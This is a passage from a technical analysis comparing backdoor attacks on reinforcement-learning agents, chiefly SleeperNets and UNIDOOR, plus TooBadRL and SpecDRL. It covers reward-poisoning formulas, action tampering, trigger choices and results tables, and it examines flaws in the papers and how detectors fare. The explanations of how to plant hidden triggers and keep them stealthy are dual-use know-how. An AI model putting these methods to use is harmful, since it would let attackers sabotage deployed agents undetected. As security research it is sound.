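Real estimates are noisy, so c may still matter at α = 1. Suppose again that the next state has a value of 4. The agent collects 6 after taking the target action in one episode, but only 2 after taking another action in a second episode. If the agent relies on its own estimate of 4 for the future, then with c = 1 the target action appears to be worth 1 − 5.4 + 3.6 = −0.8 and the other action −1 − 1.8 + 3.6 = 0.8, so the other action wrongly appears better. With c = 10, the totals are 8.2 and −8.2, and the target action appears better.

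Rathbun and colleagues also see drawbacks to a high α. Larger changes to the reward strengthen the attack, but they may make it harder for the network to generalise, and a victim who looks for unusual rewards may notice them.

### An error in the preceding reward

The published pseudo-code does not quite reproduce the reward equation. It changes the preceding reward as follows:

new rₜ₋₁ = rₜ₋₁ − γ × (new rₜ) + γV̂(sₜ)

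The equation subtracts γ times the *value* of the triggered state, which includes what comes after it. The pseudo-code subtracts γ times the backdoor *reward*, from which the attacker may already have removed the future. In the follow-up paper, Rathbun and colleagues use a simpler rule for Q-Incept:

new rₜ₋₁ = rₜ₋₁ − γ × (new rₜ − old rₜ)

This offsets the change at the poisoned step exactly, as long as no limit on the rewards gets in the way.

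The table applies all three rules to the earlier example, with α and c both set to 1. It assumes that the agent took the target action and always does so when it sees the trigger. The old reward at the altered step is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4.

| Rule | Preceding reward | Discounted total from that step |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 1.00 | 5.50 |
| Reward equation | 4.60 | 5.50 |
| SleeperNets pseudo-code | 7.84 | 8.74 |
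| Follow-up paper's rule | 4.60 | 5.50 |

The pseudo-code leaves a surplus of γ²V̂(sₜ₊₁) = 0.81 × 4 = 3.24. The surplus is the same for every α and c because the new rₜ cancels out of the total. It disappears only when no reward follows the altered step. The correction is therefore approximate even with perfect value estimates, and Lemma 2 does not strictly apply to the algorithm as printed.

The damage is probably small at low poisoning rates. If one step in 200 is poisoned, a surplus of 3.24 averages 0.016 per step. The surplus also tends to be largest on steps that lead to valuable states, which a well-trained agent already prefers.

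### When removing the future matters

Rathbun and colleagues tested α at 0, 0.5 and 1, with two values of c for each task and three training runs for each combination. On Breakout and Safety Car, the attack success rate was 100% in every case. The table shows average success rates for the other tasks. It omits the higher c for Q\*bert and Bitcoin trading, where the rate was always at least 99.9%.

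| Task | c | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 5 | 23.2% | 29.1% | 97.1% |
| Car Racing | 10 | 22.3% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Highway Merge | 5 | 28.5% | 33.1% | 33.5% |
| Highway Merge | 10 | 83.5% | 78.0% | 99.3% |
| Q\*bert | 1 | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.05 | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |

Car Racing gives the clearest evidence that removing the future return helps the attack. With α at 0, the success rate stayed between 22% and 24% when c was doubled. With α at 1, it was close to 100% for both values of c. The agent's benign return stayed at 97% of normal or better in both cases. At α = 0 and c = 10, SleeperNets had a lower success rate than TrojDRL, so access to the finished episode was not enough by itself on this task.

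The task may explain this. In Car Racing, the target action is a right turn, which can easily send the car into a spin on a left-hand bend. Most of the lost reward then comes in later steps, and a modest c does not offset it. In Bitcoin trading, the agent can reverse a bad bet the next day, so the loss falls mainly on the poisoned step. The attacker overwrites that step's reward anyway, which leaves little future loss to cancel.

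The averages combine successful and failed runs. In Car Racing with α = 0.5 and c = 10, three runs averaged 73.7% with a standard deviation of 45.6 percentage points, which is possible only if two runs reached 100% and the third about 21%. The 66.7% average for Bitcoin trading likewise means that two runs succeeded and one failed, so the dip at α = 0.5 may be due to chance.

According to the theorem, any positive c should work with exact values and α = 1, but on Highway Merge only one of the three runs learned the backdoor at c = 5. Raising c to 10 fixed this. A large c could also replace α on this task. In a separate test with α = 0, the success rate rose from 83.6% at c = 10 to 98.9% at c = 20 and 100% at c = 40.

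An attacker therefore still has to choose settings, although a poor choice does less harm than with a fixed reward. In their main comparison, Rathbun and colleagues report the best combination of settings for each task. For Safety Car, that was α = 0 and the lower c, so the attack did not remove any of the future return. The agent kept 96.5% of its normal return with those settings and 73.6% with α = 1, but the standard deviations of 25 and 43 points are too large to attribute the difference to α.

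### Stopping while the backdoor works

The attacker does not have to use the whole poisoning budget. In the experiments, Rathbun and colleagues stopped poisoning whenever the current attack success rate was 100%, and resumed if it fell. They call this *annealing* the poisoning rate and applied the same rule to TrojDRL and BadRL. An attack that succeeds early in training benefits most, because it can go longer without poisoning.

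SleeperNets' poisoning rate fell to 0.001% on Breakout, a thirtieth of its budget for that task, and to 0.0006% in Bitcoin trading, about an eighth of its budget there. The follow-up paper trains Breakout agents for 15 million steps, and an average rate of 0.001% over a run that long would mean 150 altered steps.

Unlike the basic attack, annealing requires the attacker to measure the current success rate by showing the policy triggered observations during training and seeing how it responds. The published algorithm has no step for this, and Rathbun and colleagues list only states and rewards as the access SleeperNets needs. An attacker who controls the training machine could probably run the policy as well, but one who can only edit the recorded episodes could not measure the success rate this way and would have to keep poisoning or guess when to stop.

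## How does UNIDOOR work?

UNIDOOR changes the size of the backdoor reward during training and, unlike SleeperNets, does not cancel the effect of later rewards. The attacker raises the backdoor reward if the agent is slow to learn the backdoor, and lowers it if the agent gets worse at its real task. Ma and colleagues treat this as *multi-task learning*, in which a single network learns the real task and the backdoor together. The backdoor reward controls the balance between the two.

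UNIDOOR appears to exist only in its original January 2025 version. Its first author, Oubo Ma, lists it on a personal website as a preprint with no later publication. Two other papers also cite it as a 2025 work without naming a journal or conference: *Angel or Demon*, which has the same first author, and *UBA-ORL* (2026), which is about backdoors in agents that learn from fixed datasets.

### Two tasks in one network

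In tests of 38 backdoors with fixed rewards, a larger backdoor reward generally raised the attack success rate (ASR) and lowered benign task performance (BTP). An attacker who can see both scores during training can therefore tell whether to raise or lower the reward.

The backdoor is also the simpler of the two tasks, and Ma and colleagues conclude that it can dominate the network early in training, before the agent has learned much else.

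*Angel or Demon* reports that backdoored networks had a few unusually large weights, which suggests that the backdoor depends on a small number of connections. The real task depends on many more, so performance on it is harder to restore after a disturbance.

The same paper tests SAM, a training method that favours networks whose performance changes little when their weights shift slightly. In two multi-agent games, SAM lowered the BTP of agents that UNIDOOR attacked from the start of training. With one learning algorithm, BTP fell from 0.983 to 0.937 in one game and from 0.999 to 0.903 in the other. Agents trained with SAM but not attacked scored 1.000 in both. The paper attributes the drop to SAM letting the backdoor form so quickly that it dominates training. The final ASR barely changed, so these scores show damage to the real task but not how quickly the backdoor formed.

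### Performance monitoring

The attacker keeps a running score between 0 and 1 for each task. For the real task, the attacker adds up the rewards of a finished episode and mixes the total into an average:

new average = 0.99 × old average + 0.01 × latest total

This smoothing prevents one unlucky episode from changing the attack, but it also makes the score slow to react. After a sudden change in performance, the average needs 69 episodes to cover half the distance to the new level. The attacker then converts the average to a common scale:

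BTP = (average − lower bound) / (upper bound − lower bound)

In CartPole, where the bounds are 0 and 475, an average of 285 gives a BTP of 0.6. An attacker who does not know the bounds can use either the task's published target score and a random policy's results, or the highest and lowest totals seen so far.

The published formula starts the average at 0, which is a poor choice for tasks with negative totals. In Ma and colleagues' Pendulum tests, a random policy scored −1,377 and a trained agent scored −160. If these are the bounds and an agent scores −1,377 in each of its first ten episodes, its average is −132. This is above the upper bound, so the attacker would rate the agent as perfect even though it does no better than a random policy. After 69 such episodes, the agent would still have a BTP of 0.57.

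To test the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to the agent's observation and scores the response 1 if it is the target action and 0 otherwise. The attacker then smooths these scores in the same way. A continuous action counts as a match if it is within 0.05 of the target.

This test means the attacker needs more access. Ma and colleagues first say that the attacker can do the monitoring from stored transitions, but they acknowledge in an appendix that measuring the ASR requires interfering with the environment or the agent's observations. An attacker can do the poisoning itself in either the inner or the outer loop, but one who can only edit stored transitions cannot run the full method as published.

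### Initial freezing

At first, the attacker only watches. In simple tasks, poisoning starts after ten episodes. In tasks where the agent makes no visible progress early on, it starts once BTP reaches 0.05. This delay doesn't affect when the finished backdoor responds to its trigger.

Counting episodes is not always enough. In MountainCar, a car must swing back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it gets no useful signal until it reaches the top. A random policy needed 7,291 steps on average to get there, compared with 127 for a trained agent. Ten episodes could therefore pass before the agent had learned anything.

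The attacker also uses the rewards collected during the waiting period. The episode totals help set the bounds for BTP, and the individual rewards set the first range for the reward search. The waiting period does not repeat.

### Transition poisoning

After the freeze, the attacker alters single transitions, either at random or at regular intervals. Ma and colleagues tested intervals of 16 to 64 steps, which means altering between 6.3% and 1.6% of the steps. Each alteration has up to three parts:

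1. The attacker adds the trigger to the state.
2. At some of the poisoned steps, the attacker overwrites the action with the target action.
3. The attacker replaces the reward with +r if the recorded action is now the target action and with −r if it is not.

Here, r is the current backdoor reward. The attacker overwrites the action only some of the time because the agent also needs to see wrong actions penalized. TrojDRL's strong attacker mixes rewarded and penalized actions for a similar reason.

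Unlike in SleeperNets, the attacker does not subtract later rewards or correct the preceding step, so r still has to outweigh the harm that follows if the agent really takes the target action.

Overwriting an action in the stored record can hide that harm. In the driving example, suppose the car moved left and then earned later rewards worth 1.71. The attacker changes the recorded action to "right" and sets r to 1. The move to the right then seems to be worth 1 + 1.71 = 2.71, because the record shows the safe future that followed the move to the left. Without the overwriting, a real move to the right would be worth 1 − 9 = −8. Changing the action before it reaches the simulator doesn't hide the harm, because the car then does move right and crash.

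### Why continuous actions need tampering

In a robot task, an action may be an exact torque for every motor, so the agent may never produce the target action on its own. If it doesn't, every poisoned transition carries a penalty, and the agent doesn't learn which action would have been rewarded.

A rough calculation shows how fast the problem grows. Suppose each torque can be anything from −1 to 1, the target is 1 for every motor, and a match must lie within a distance of 0.05. If the agent picked torques evenly at random, the chances would be:

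| Motors | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 40 |
| 3 | About 1 in 122,000 |
| 6 | About 1 in 51 billion |

With three motors, an attacker who poisoned one in every 32 of a million steps would expect about 0.26 matches. This estimate assumes that the policy picks torques evenly. Real policies do not, and many often use extreme values, so the true chances may be much better. By overwriting the action, the attacker no longer has to rely on chance.

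For continuous tasks, UNIDOOR also adds random noise of up to 0.025 to each component of the overwritten action, so the agent trains on slightly different versions of the target. More noise weakened the attack, and widening the tolerance did not reliably help. Ma and colleagues suggest that a loose target makes the link between the trigger and the action less clear.

*Angel or Demon* uses action tampering in all four attacks it tests, including SleeperNets, because target actions are otherwise too rare. Its SleeperNets results are therefore for a modified version of the attack.

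### Expected performance

To adjust the reward, the attacker needs to know whether each score is too low for the current stage of training. Ma and colleagues use two straight lines that start at 0 when the freeze ends:

expected BTP = 0.97 × (t − t_f) / (t_n − t_f)

expected ASR = 0.97 × (t − t_f) / (t_b − t_f)

Here, t is the current time and t_f is the end of the freeze. The agent should have learned the real task by t_n, which is 75% of the way through training, and the backdoor by t_b, which is 50% of the way through. Both expectations stay at 0.97 after that. If the freeze ends 5% of the way through, the attacker expects:

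| Training completed | Expected BTP | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 75% or more | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Ma and colleagues call these expectations conservative. Agents usually improve faster than linearly once they start to learn, so a modest target keeps the attacker from changing the reward too often, which could destabilise both tasks.

The final level of 0.97 is harder to reach. The finished backdoors had an average ASR of 0.855 on the Gym tasks, so many of them would have been below the expected level for the second half of training.

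The lines also depend on the total length of training. Ma and colleagues say the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's training schedule, but the attacker does need a reasonable estimate of it. In their Gym tests, changing t_n and t_b by up to 20% had little effect.

### Adaptive exploration

The search begins with the range of rewards the agent received during the freeze. The attacker usually starts in the middle of this range. If all the rewards were equal, as in CartPole, the attacker starts at that value and extends the range upwards by one step.

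In the *expansion phase*, the attacker looks for a reward large enough to plant the backdoor. At each check, the attacker raises the reward by a fixed step if BTP meets its expectation but ASR does not, and moves the upper end of the range to keep the reward in the middle.

Once ASR has levelled off, the *contraction phase* begins. If BTP is below expectation and not improving, the current reward is probably too high, so it becomes the new upper end of the range. If ASR is below expectation and not improving, the reward is probably too low, so it becomes the new lower end. In both cases, the attacker then moves the reward to the middle of the new range.

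Suppose the range starts at 1 to 5 and the step size is 1:

| Phase | What the attacker sees | Range | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The freeze has ended | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Expansion | BTP meets its expectation, ASR does not | 1 to 7 | 4 |
| Expansion | BTP meets its expectation, ASR does not | 1 to 9 | 5 |
| Contraction | BTP is too low and falling | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Contraction | ASR is too low and falling | 3 to 5 | 4 |

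The first expansion step raises the reward to 4. The upper end becomes 2 × 4 − 1 = 7, so 4 is halfway between 1 and 7. The first contraction undoes both expansion steps and returns the reward to 3. The second contraction excludes everything below 3 and sets the reward to 4, which the attacker had already tried during the expansion.

In the contraction phase, the range can only shrink, so the attacker cannot reverse a mistake. If BTP drops for a reason unrelated to the backdoor, the attacker still discards the upper part of the range. Rounding can also end the search early, because the attacker rounds the midpoint up when both ends are whole numbers. In the example, another fall in BTP would narrow the range to between 3 and 4. The midpoint of 3.5 would round up to 4, and the reward would then stay at 4 however badly the agent performed.

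By the end, UNIDOOR may therefore be using a fixed reward much like TrojDRL's, but the attacker has chosen it during the victim's training run, without trial runs beforehand.

### Gaps in the search rule

In the expansion phase, the attacker also raises the reward if ASR minus BTP has grown or stayed the same since the last check. This second condition is harder to justify. Ma and colleagues describe it as the gap between the scores narrowing, and say that raising the reward keeps training in balance.

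But the gap can also narrow because the agent is getting worse at its real task. Suppose ASR stays at 0.40 while BTP falls from 0.60 to 0.50. ASR minus BTP then rises from −0.20 to −0.10, so the attacker increases the reward. Ma and colleagues say that a larger reward tends to reduce BTP further. The contraction phase may reverse this drop later, but it begins only when ASR has levelled off, and the published algorithm doesn't define how to determine that.

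The rule for the starting range is also incomplete because it covers only positive rewards, and rewards in Pendulum are never positive. A negative r would penalise the target action and reward every other action, so the attacker would need a different starting point there.

UNIDOOR avoids choosing r by hand for each task, but it has about a dozen other settings, and the attacker must judge whether a task is simple enough to end the freeze after ten episodes. Ma and colleagues still say that it works without expert knowledge or extensive trial and error. Most of the settings they varied on the Gym tasks made little difference, including the step size and the upper bound for BTP, which they tested with an error of 20%. Overestimating the lower bound did slightly more harm because it makes BTP look too low.

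### No proof that the search succeeds

UNIDOOR has no theorems like those in SleeperNets. Ma and colleagues do not prove that the target action becomes the best choice in triggered states, or that the search finds a workable reward whenever one exists. They rely on their observation that a larger reward strengthens the backdoor and weakens the real task.

Even with that pattern, there may be no reward that satisfies both aims. UNIDOOR uses the same r in every triggered state, but a dangerous merge may require a much larger reward than an empty road. A reward large enough for the merge may damage the agent's ordinary driving.

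The search may also be too slow. For example, if the target action forfeits a reward of 1 on every later step and the discount factor is 0.99, the backdoor reward must exceed 49.5. An attacker who starts at 1 and adds 1 at each check would need 49 increases, unless action tampering hid the loss of future rewards.

Rathbun and colleagues found that reward clipping defeats attacks that rely on rewards far outside a task's natural range. Clipping would also limit UNIDOOR's search. The search starts from rewards the task has produced, but expansion can raise r above them, and any increase beyond the victim's clipping limit would have no effect.

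### Removing the modules one at a time

Ma and colleagues tested the modules by removing them and comparing the harmonic mean of BTP and ASR, which they call comprehensive performance (CP):

CP = 2 × BTP × ASR / (BTP + ASR)

The UNIDOOR paper calculates CP for each scenario before averaging, which penalises an attack that works in some scenarios and fails in others. For example, if BTP is 1 in two scenarios but ASR is 1 in one and 0 in the other, the average CP is 0.5. Averaging the ASRs first would give 0.67. CP also gives ASR and BTP equal weight, so an attack with an ASR of 1 and a BTP of 0.8 scores the same as one with an ASR of 0.8 and a BTP of 1.

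The tests covered the six Gym tasks, two multi-agent games and three robot tasks in the PyBullet physics simulator. Monitoring and poisoning are essential to the attack, so Ma and colleagues removed only part of each, namely the smoothing and the action tampering. The table shows the average CP:

| Version | Gym | Multi-agent games | PyBullet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full UNIDOOR | 0.895 | 0.589 | 0.872 |
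| Without smoothing | 0.887 | 0.328 | 0.833 |
| Without initial freezing | 0.894 | 0.221 | 0.918 |
| Without action tampering | 0.870 | 0.104 | 0.450 |
| Without the reward search | 0.508 | 0.056 | 0.020 |

Removing the reward search weakened the attack the most in every case. In PyBullet, ASR fell from 0.888 to 0.011, while BTP rose to 0.986. The agents performed their normal task well and almost entirely ignored the trigger, as one would expect if the backdoor reward was too small.

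The search helps less than this result suggests, however. Ma and colleagues do not say which reward they used when they switched the search off. In their main experiments, TrojDRL, which uses a fixed reward of ±1, had an average CP of about 0.80 on the same PyBullet tasks. The fall to 0.020 therefore shows only that the reward left in place was a bad one. Compared with ±1, the search improved CP in PyBullet by about 0.07.

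The results without action tampering fit the explanation about chance. Removing tampering lowered CP by 0.485 in the multi-agent games and by 0.422 in PyBullet, where all actions are continuous. It lowered CP by only 0.025 in Gym, where four of the six tasks offer only a few discrete actions. Even without tampering, the PyBullet backdoors had an ASR of 0.421. Their targets are maximum torques, which the agents probably produced more often than a uniform random choice would.

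Smoothing and initial freezing made a large difference only in the multi-agent games. Ma and colleagues write that removing them causes "varying degrees of performance degradation", but in PyBullet the attack improved without initial freezing, with BTP rising from 0.897 to 0.944 and ASR from 0.888 to 0.910. In Gym, CP differed by only 0.001. The ablation results are averages of three runs with no reported spread, so small differences may be due to chance.

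The claim that every module is needed therefore doesn't hold across all the tasks. The reward search helped in all three groups, action tampering mattered mainly for continuous actions, and the freeze was clearly useful only in the multi-agent games. Ma and colleagues introduced the freeze to protect the real task from the backdoor, but in those games it helped the backdoor instead. Without it, BTP rose from 0.944 to 1.000 and ASR fell from 0.533 to 0.174. One possible reason is that the freeze also supplies the rewards for the starting range, so removing it may have given the search a worse starting point.

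## How do the triggers and the timing of the two attacks differ?

SleeperNets uses triggers that should never occur in the normal task, such as a checkerboard or an impossible sensor reading. UNIDOOR sets one state variable to a chosen value, and some of the values it uses also occur normally. In both attacks, the agent reacts as soon as the trigger appears and returns to normal when it disappears. SleeperNets starts planting the backdoor in the first episode, whereas UNIDOOR first lets the agent train normally for a while.

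Neither attack has a single trigger pattern that works on every agent, though the word "universal" might suggest one. In SleeperNets, the agent reacts to the trigger without a delay, despite what "sleeper" might suggest, and the attacker makes the edits after each episode ends. UNIDOOR has a built-in delay before it plants the backdoor, but it doesn't delay the backdoor's activation.

### A separate trigger for each action

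The UNIDOOR paper lists 53 backdoor designs for 11 tasks. Each design specifies which variable to change, what value to give it and which action the agent should then take. An attacker who moves from CartPole to Lunar Lander needs a new variable, value and target action, and can reuse only the procedure for finding the backdoor reward.

An agent can have several backdoors at once. Of the 53 designs, 31 have one trigger and 22 have two to four. In one CartPole design, a cart position of −4.8 or a cart speed of 100 triggers a push to the right, while a pole angle of −0.42 or a pole rotation speed of −100 triggers a push to the left. The attacker poisons the training for each trigger in turn.

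Extra triggers usually make the attack less reliable. The average attack success rate (ASR) across all tasks was 0.850 with one trigger and 0.677 with several. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the agent having to learn more trigger-action pairs from the same amount of poisoning. In CartPole, however, the ASR stayed at 0.98, while in the multi-agent game WorldCom it fell from 0.976 to 0.049 with one of the two learning algorithms.

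Rathbun and colleagues give each agent one trigger and one target action. Their theory also covers only this case.

### Patterns and set values

In the four image tasks, the SleeperNets trigger is a 6-by-6-pixel checkerboard, which covers 36 of the 7,396 pixels in each image, or about 0.5%. Rathbun and colleagues put it on all four images that make up an observation. If an attacker held such a pattern in front of a real camera, it would appear in the newest image first and be in all four only after four frames. The published tests use only observations with the pattern on all four images, so they don't show how an agent reacts when only some of the images contain it.

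In Safety Car, the robot navigation task, the trigger changes sensor readings because the task has no images. The robot has 16 lidar sensors that measure how close it is to objects called vases. The trigger sets four of these readings to 1, as if there were a vase directly in front of the robot, behind it and on each side. This can never happen normally, because the task contains only one vase.

The on-off signal used in Bitcoin trading is less realistic than the other two triggers because the victim's network must already have an input for the signal, and an attacker who can only edit training records cannot add one.

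UNIDOOR's triggers are simpler. In the CartPole example, the attacker replaces the cart's position with −4.8 and leaves the other three numbers unchanged. (A caption in the paper gives the value as −10, but the list of designs gives −4.8.) Most of the trigger values for the Gym tasks lie at one end of the variable's range.

Neither paper optimises its triggers. Rathbun and colleagues use the same handmade trigger for every attack they compare, so that differences in the results come from the poisoning method. They note that any backdoor attack could add trigger optimisation, and expect it would let SleeperNets work with fewer poisoned steps. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that success depends on the choice of trigger and target action as well as the reward, and leave trigger optimisation to future work.

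### Values that occur in normal operation

The SleeperNets proofs assume that triggered states never occur in the normal task. Ma and colleagues instead define triggered states as a subset of the normal ones. In practice, their triggers range from impossible values to everyday ones:

| Task | Trigger | Target action | Does the value occur normally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Cart position of −4.8 | Push right | No, the episode ends once the cart is more than 2.4 from the centre |
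| Acrobot | Cosine of the first joint's angle set to 1 | Apply a torque of −1 | Yes, it is close to 1 at the start of every episode |
| MountainCar | Car position of −0.07 | Do not accelerate | Yes, the car passes this point on its way to the top |
| Lunar Lander | Leg contact set to 0 | Fire the right engine | Yes, it is 0 whenever that leg is off the ground |

The MountainCar entry may be a mistake, since −0.07 is also the car's lowest possible speed, and the authors may have meant that variable.

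The Lunar Lander trigger, which sets leg contact to 0, is the strangest because it changes nothing while the craft is in the air. The poisoned steps then reward the agent for firing the right engine in the same states where it has to learn how to land. Ma and colleagues report only an average over all the single-trigger designs for Lunar Lander, so the effect of this conflict is unclear.

Their formula for stealth would not reveal the problem either, because it compares the poisoned agent with a clean one only in states outside the triggered set. If that set includes most of the flight, the agent could fly badly and still meet the definition of stealth. Benign task performance (BTP) is a better check because it counts rewards from whole episodes.

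Ordinary values also make a success rate harder to interpret. In CartPole, a pole angle of −0.42 means the pole is leaning far to the left, and the target action is to push the cart left, which is also how a clean agent would try to catch the pole. Rathbun and colleagues avoided changing Bitcoin prices for this reason. UNIDOOR's success rates count every match with the target action, including those a clean agent would have produced.

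Ordinary values, however, help an attacker avoid detection. A victim could catch the impossible lidar reading with a rule that allows only one vase, and the CartPole trigger with a limit on the cart's position. Such limits would not catch the Acrobot trigger, because a cosine of 1 is a normal value. Checking that the squares of the angle's sine and cosine add up to 1 might still catch it, because changing only one of them usually breaks this rule.

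Measurements from mobile phone networks show the same pattern. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that learns how measurements normally vary together and flags departures. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.98 or higher when the trigger lay outside normal variation. When the trigger's changes to the measurements overlapped with normal variation, the score fell to between 0.52 and 0.62 for three of the four attacks. A small neural network that examined relationships between the measurements still scored 1.00.

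### When the attacker plants the backdoor

A SleeperNets attacker can poison the record of the first episode, before the agent has learned anything, while a UNIDOOR attacker starts only when the initial freeze ends.

| | SleeperNets | UNIDOOR |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the trigger | Pixel pattern, set of lidar readings or extra input | One state variable set to a chosen value |
| Triggers per agent | One | One to four |
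| Start of poisoning | First episode | After a waiting period |
| When the attacker alters a step | After the episode ends | During the episode or later, in the stored record |
| Alters actions | No | Yes, at some of the poisoned steps |
| How long activation lasts | As long as the trigger is in the observation | As long as the trigger is in the observation |

Ma and colleagues also describe an attacker who begins much later, downloading a trained agent from a sharing platform, adding a backdoor through further training and uploading it again. They tested this on the six Gym tasks and report that the ASR fell by 10.5 percentage points, to 0.745, for single backdoors and rose by 1.1 points, to 0.688, for multiple backdoors.

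However, these changes compare the six Gym tasks with an average that also includes the harder multi-agent and robot tasks. A comparison with the Gym tasks alone gives a different result:

| | Planted from the start of training | Planted in a trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, single backdoor | 0.870 | 0.745 |
| ASR, several backdoors | 0.840 | 0.688 |

The reported rise for several backdoors is therefore actually a fall of about 15 points. Ma and colleagues suggest that networks become less able to learn new things as training goes on, which may partly explain the fall. But for single backdoors, the ASR rose slightly on CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum. It fell most on Bipedal Walker, from 0.891 to 0.333.

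### When the backdoor acts

In both papers, the policy picks each action from the current observation. If that observation contains the trigger, the agent tends to take the target action at that step, then returns to its normal behaviour once the trigger is gone. The damage can last longer than the trigger, for example if the action causes a car to crash.

The attacker must keep the trigger in view to keep control. Ma and colleagues tested this by leaving it on for whole episodes. In CartPole, the agent normally balanced the pole for about 495 steps, but for only 10 or 11 with the trigger on. In Lunar Lander, the average score fell from 238 to −859, far worse than a random agent's score. The tests do not show how few triggered steps would cause a failure.

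With some other attacks, the agent can continue the unwanted behaviour after the trigger has disappeared. Rathbun and colleagues mention one by Yang and colleagues (2019) that does this by targeting recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Such lasting behaviour is closer to what "sleeper" suggests, but SleeperNets does not work this way.

### A different attack under the same name

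Uddin and colleagues also include an attack they call SleeperNets, but their version places the trigger on an unbroken run of steps, which they call a "wake segment". The original attacker picks steps at random from the whole record, so the poisoned steps need not be consecutive.

The reward is different too:

reward = (1 − α) × TrojDRL-style reward + α × fixed reward

The TrojDRL-style reward adds a bonus to the task's own reward if the agent takes the target action and subtracts a penalty if it takes the alternative. The fixed reward is one set number for the target action and another for the alternative.

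In the original attack, α controls how much of the estimated future return the attacker subtracts. In this version, α only sets the mix of two rewards, neither of which takes later rewards into account. At α = 1, the poisoned reward is fixed, which is the approach SleeperNets was meant to replace. This version also leaves out the correction to the preceding step, so its results are not evidence of how well the original reward method works.

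### TooBadRL: choosing the variable and the value

In a later paper, *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a badly chosen trigger can make an attack fail or damage the agent's normal performance. They describe UNIDOOR's trigger as a simple, unoptimised value. Their own attack optimises when to start poisoning, which variable to change and what value to give it.

The attacker first waits until the agent has stopped improving. The attacker compares recent performance scores with earlier ones in a statistical test and starts poisoning when the improvement is no longer significant. With the suggested settings of five scores in each group and a 5% threshold, an improvement is significant only if all five recent scores are higher than the earlier scores they are paired with. One low recent score can therefore make the attacker start poisoning while the agent is still learning.

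Li and colleagues report that poisoning from the start kept normal performance near zero on Hopper, the one-legged robot task. On most of the tasks they tested, a fixed waiting period worked best when it lasted at least 40% to 50% of training, much longer than UNIDOOR's ten episodes. But SleeperNets starts immediately and kept at least 96.5% of the normal return on its six tasks, and UNIDOOR did slightly better on the PyBullet robot tasks without its waiting period. Whether an attack needs a delay probably depends on the backdoor reward and the task.

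To choose the variable, the attacker estimates how much each one influences the agent's decisions, using a method based on *Shapley values*. In game theory, these divide a joint result among the players who contributed to it. The attacker treats the state variables as the players, replaces different combinations of them with average values, observes how the agent's output changes, and picks the variable with the largest average effect.

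The attacker then searches for the value of that variable that makes the agent most likely to take the target action. Li and colleagues compared this with simpler choices, using the harmonic mean of normal performance and ASR as the score:

| Task | Optimised value | Midpoint | Maximum | Random value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.999 | 0.879 | 0.687 | 0.294 |
| Bipedal Walker | 0.980 | 0.708 | 0.527 | 0.199 |
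| Pendulum | 0.971 | 0.904 | 0.692 | 0.258 |
| Hopper | 0.983 | 0.733 | 0.410 | 0.162 |

Extreme values did much worse than optimised ones, and worse than the midpoint of the observed range. This is a problem for UNIDOOR, which often uses extremes. The exact scores should be read with some caution, because the same attack with the same learning algorithm scored 0.999 on Acrobot in this test but 0.946 in the main comparison.

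In that main comparison, TooBadRL had a higher average score than UNIDOOR on all nine tasks. The gap was large on Hopper (0.822 against 0.491) but tiny on the running robot Half Cheetah (0.724 against 0.719). TooBadRL also uses a different reward and adjusts how often it poisons, so the trigger may not account for the whole difference. Li and colleagues did not test SleeperNets.

The search for a value also makes the backdoor harder to distinguish from an adversarial example. Before poisoning the agent, the attacker looks for a value that pushes it towards the target action. Part of the later success may therefore come from a weakness the agent already had. Kiourti and colleagues' definition of a backdoor excludes such weaknesses.

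The search also needs more access than Li and colleagues acknowledge. They assume the attacker does not know the structure of the agent's network, but the published method calculates gradients through that network. BadRL's trigger optimisation requires the same access.

Li and colleagues also tried two defences. Neural Cleanse, which looks for hidden triggers, found none in the four tasks tested. A second method, which filters the agent's observations, lowered the attack's score by less than 6%. Their main results cover only optimised triggers, so those results do not show whether optimisation made the attack harder to stop.

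### SpecDRL: hiding the trigger

*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an attack called SpecDRL. To make the trigger hard to notice, SpecDRL hides it in the parts of the observation that are least sensitive to change, whereas TooBadRL searches for the variable with the most influence. If an honest agent also ignores such small changes, SpecDRL's triggers would fit Kiourti and colleagues' definition of a backdoor better than TooBadRL's.

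SpecDRL is an outer-loop attack like SleeperNets, but it selects which steps to poison using the rewards still to come in the episode and the error in the agent's value estimates, rather than at random. It also sets the false rewards so that the agent's value estimates stay nearly consistent with one another. The reasoning is that earlier outer-loop attacks had to trade off a hidden trigger, few poisoned steps and consistent values.

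In tests on 12 Atari games, SpecDRL reached nearly 100% success, and agents learned the backdoor faster while still performing normally without the trigger. The success rate is not much of an advance, because TrojDRL had already reached 99% to 100% on Atari games with a plain patch of pixels. The faster learning matters more, as does the claim that SpecDRL's triggers are harder to see. Tests on Atari games alone cannot show whether either advantage carries over to tasks such as Highway Merge, where the older attacks struggled.

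## How stealthy is each attack, and by what measure?

"Stealth" can mean that the poisoned agent still does its job well, that the attacker alters few training steps, that each alteration is small, or that the attack needs little access to the victim's system. SleeperNets can work with very few altered steps, and its agents kept nearly all of their normal performance, but its false rewards can be so large that a simple range check finds them. UNIDOOR alters a much larger share of the steps and also doesn't limit the size of its rewards. Both attacks need deep access to the training process, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 describe backdoors that need less.

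### Normal performance without the trigger

SleeperNets defines stealth by value, meaning that the poisoned agent should earn about as much reward as a clean one when the trigger is absent. UNIDOOR defines it by behaviour, so in every state without a trigger, the poisoned policy should give each action about the same probability as a clean policy does. It proposes measuring the difference with a metric such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities match and increases as they differ more.

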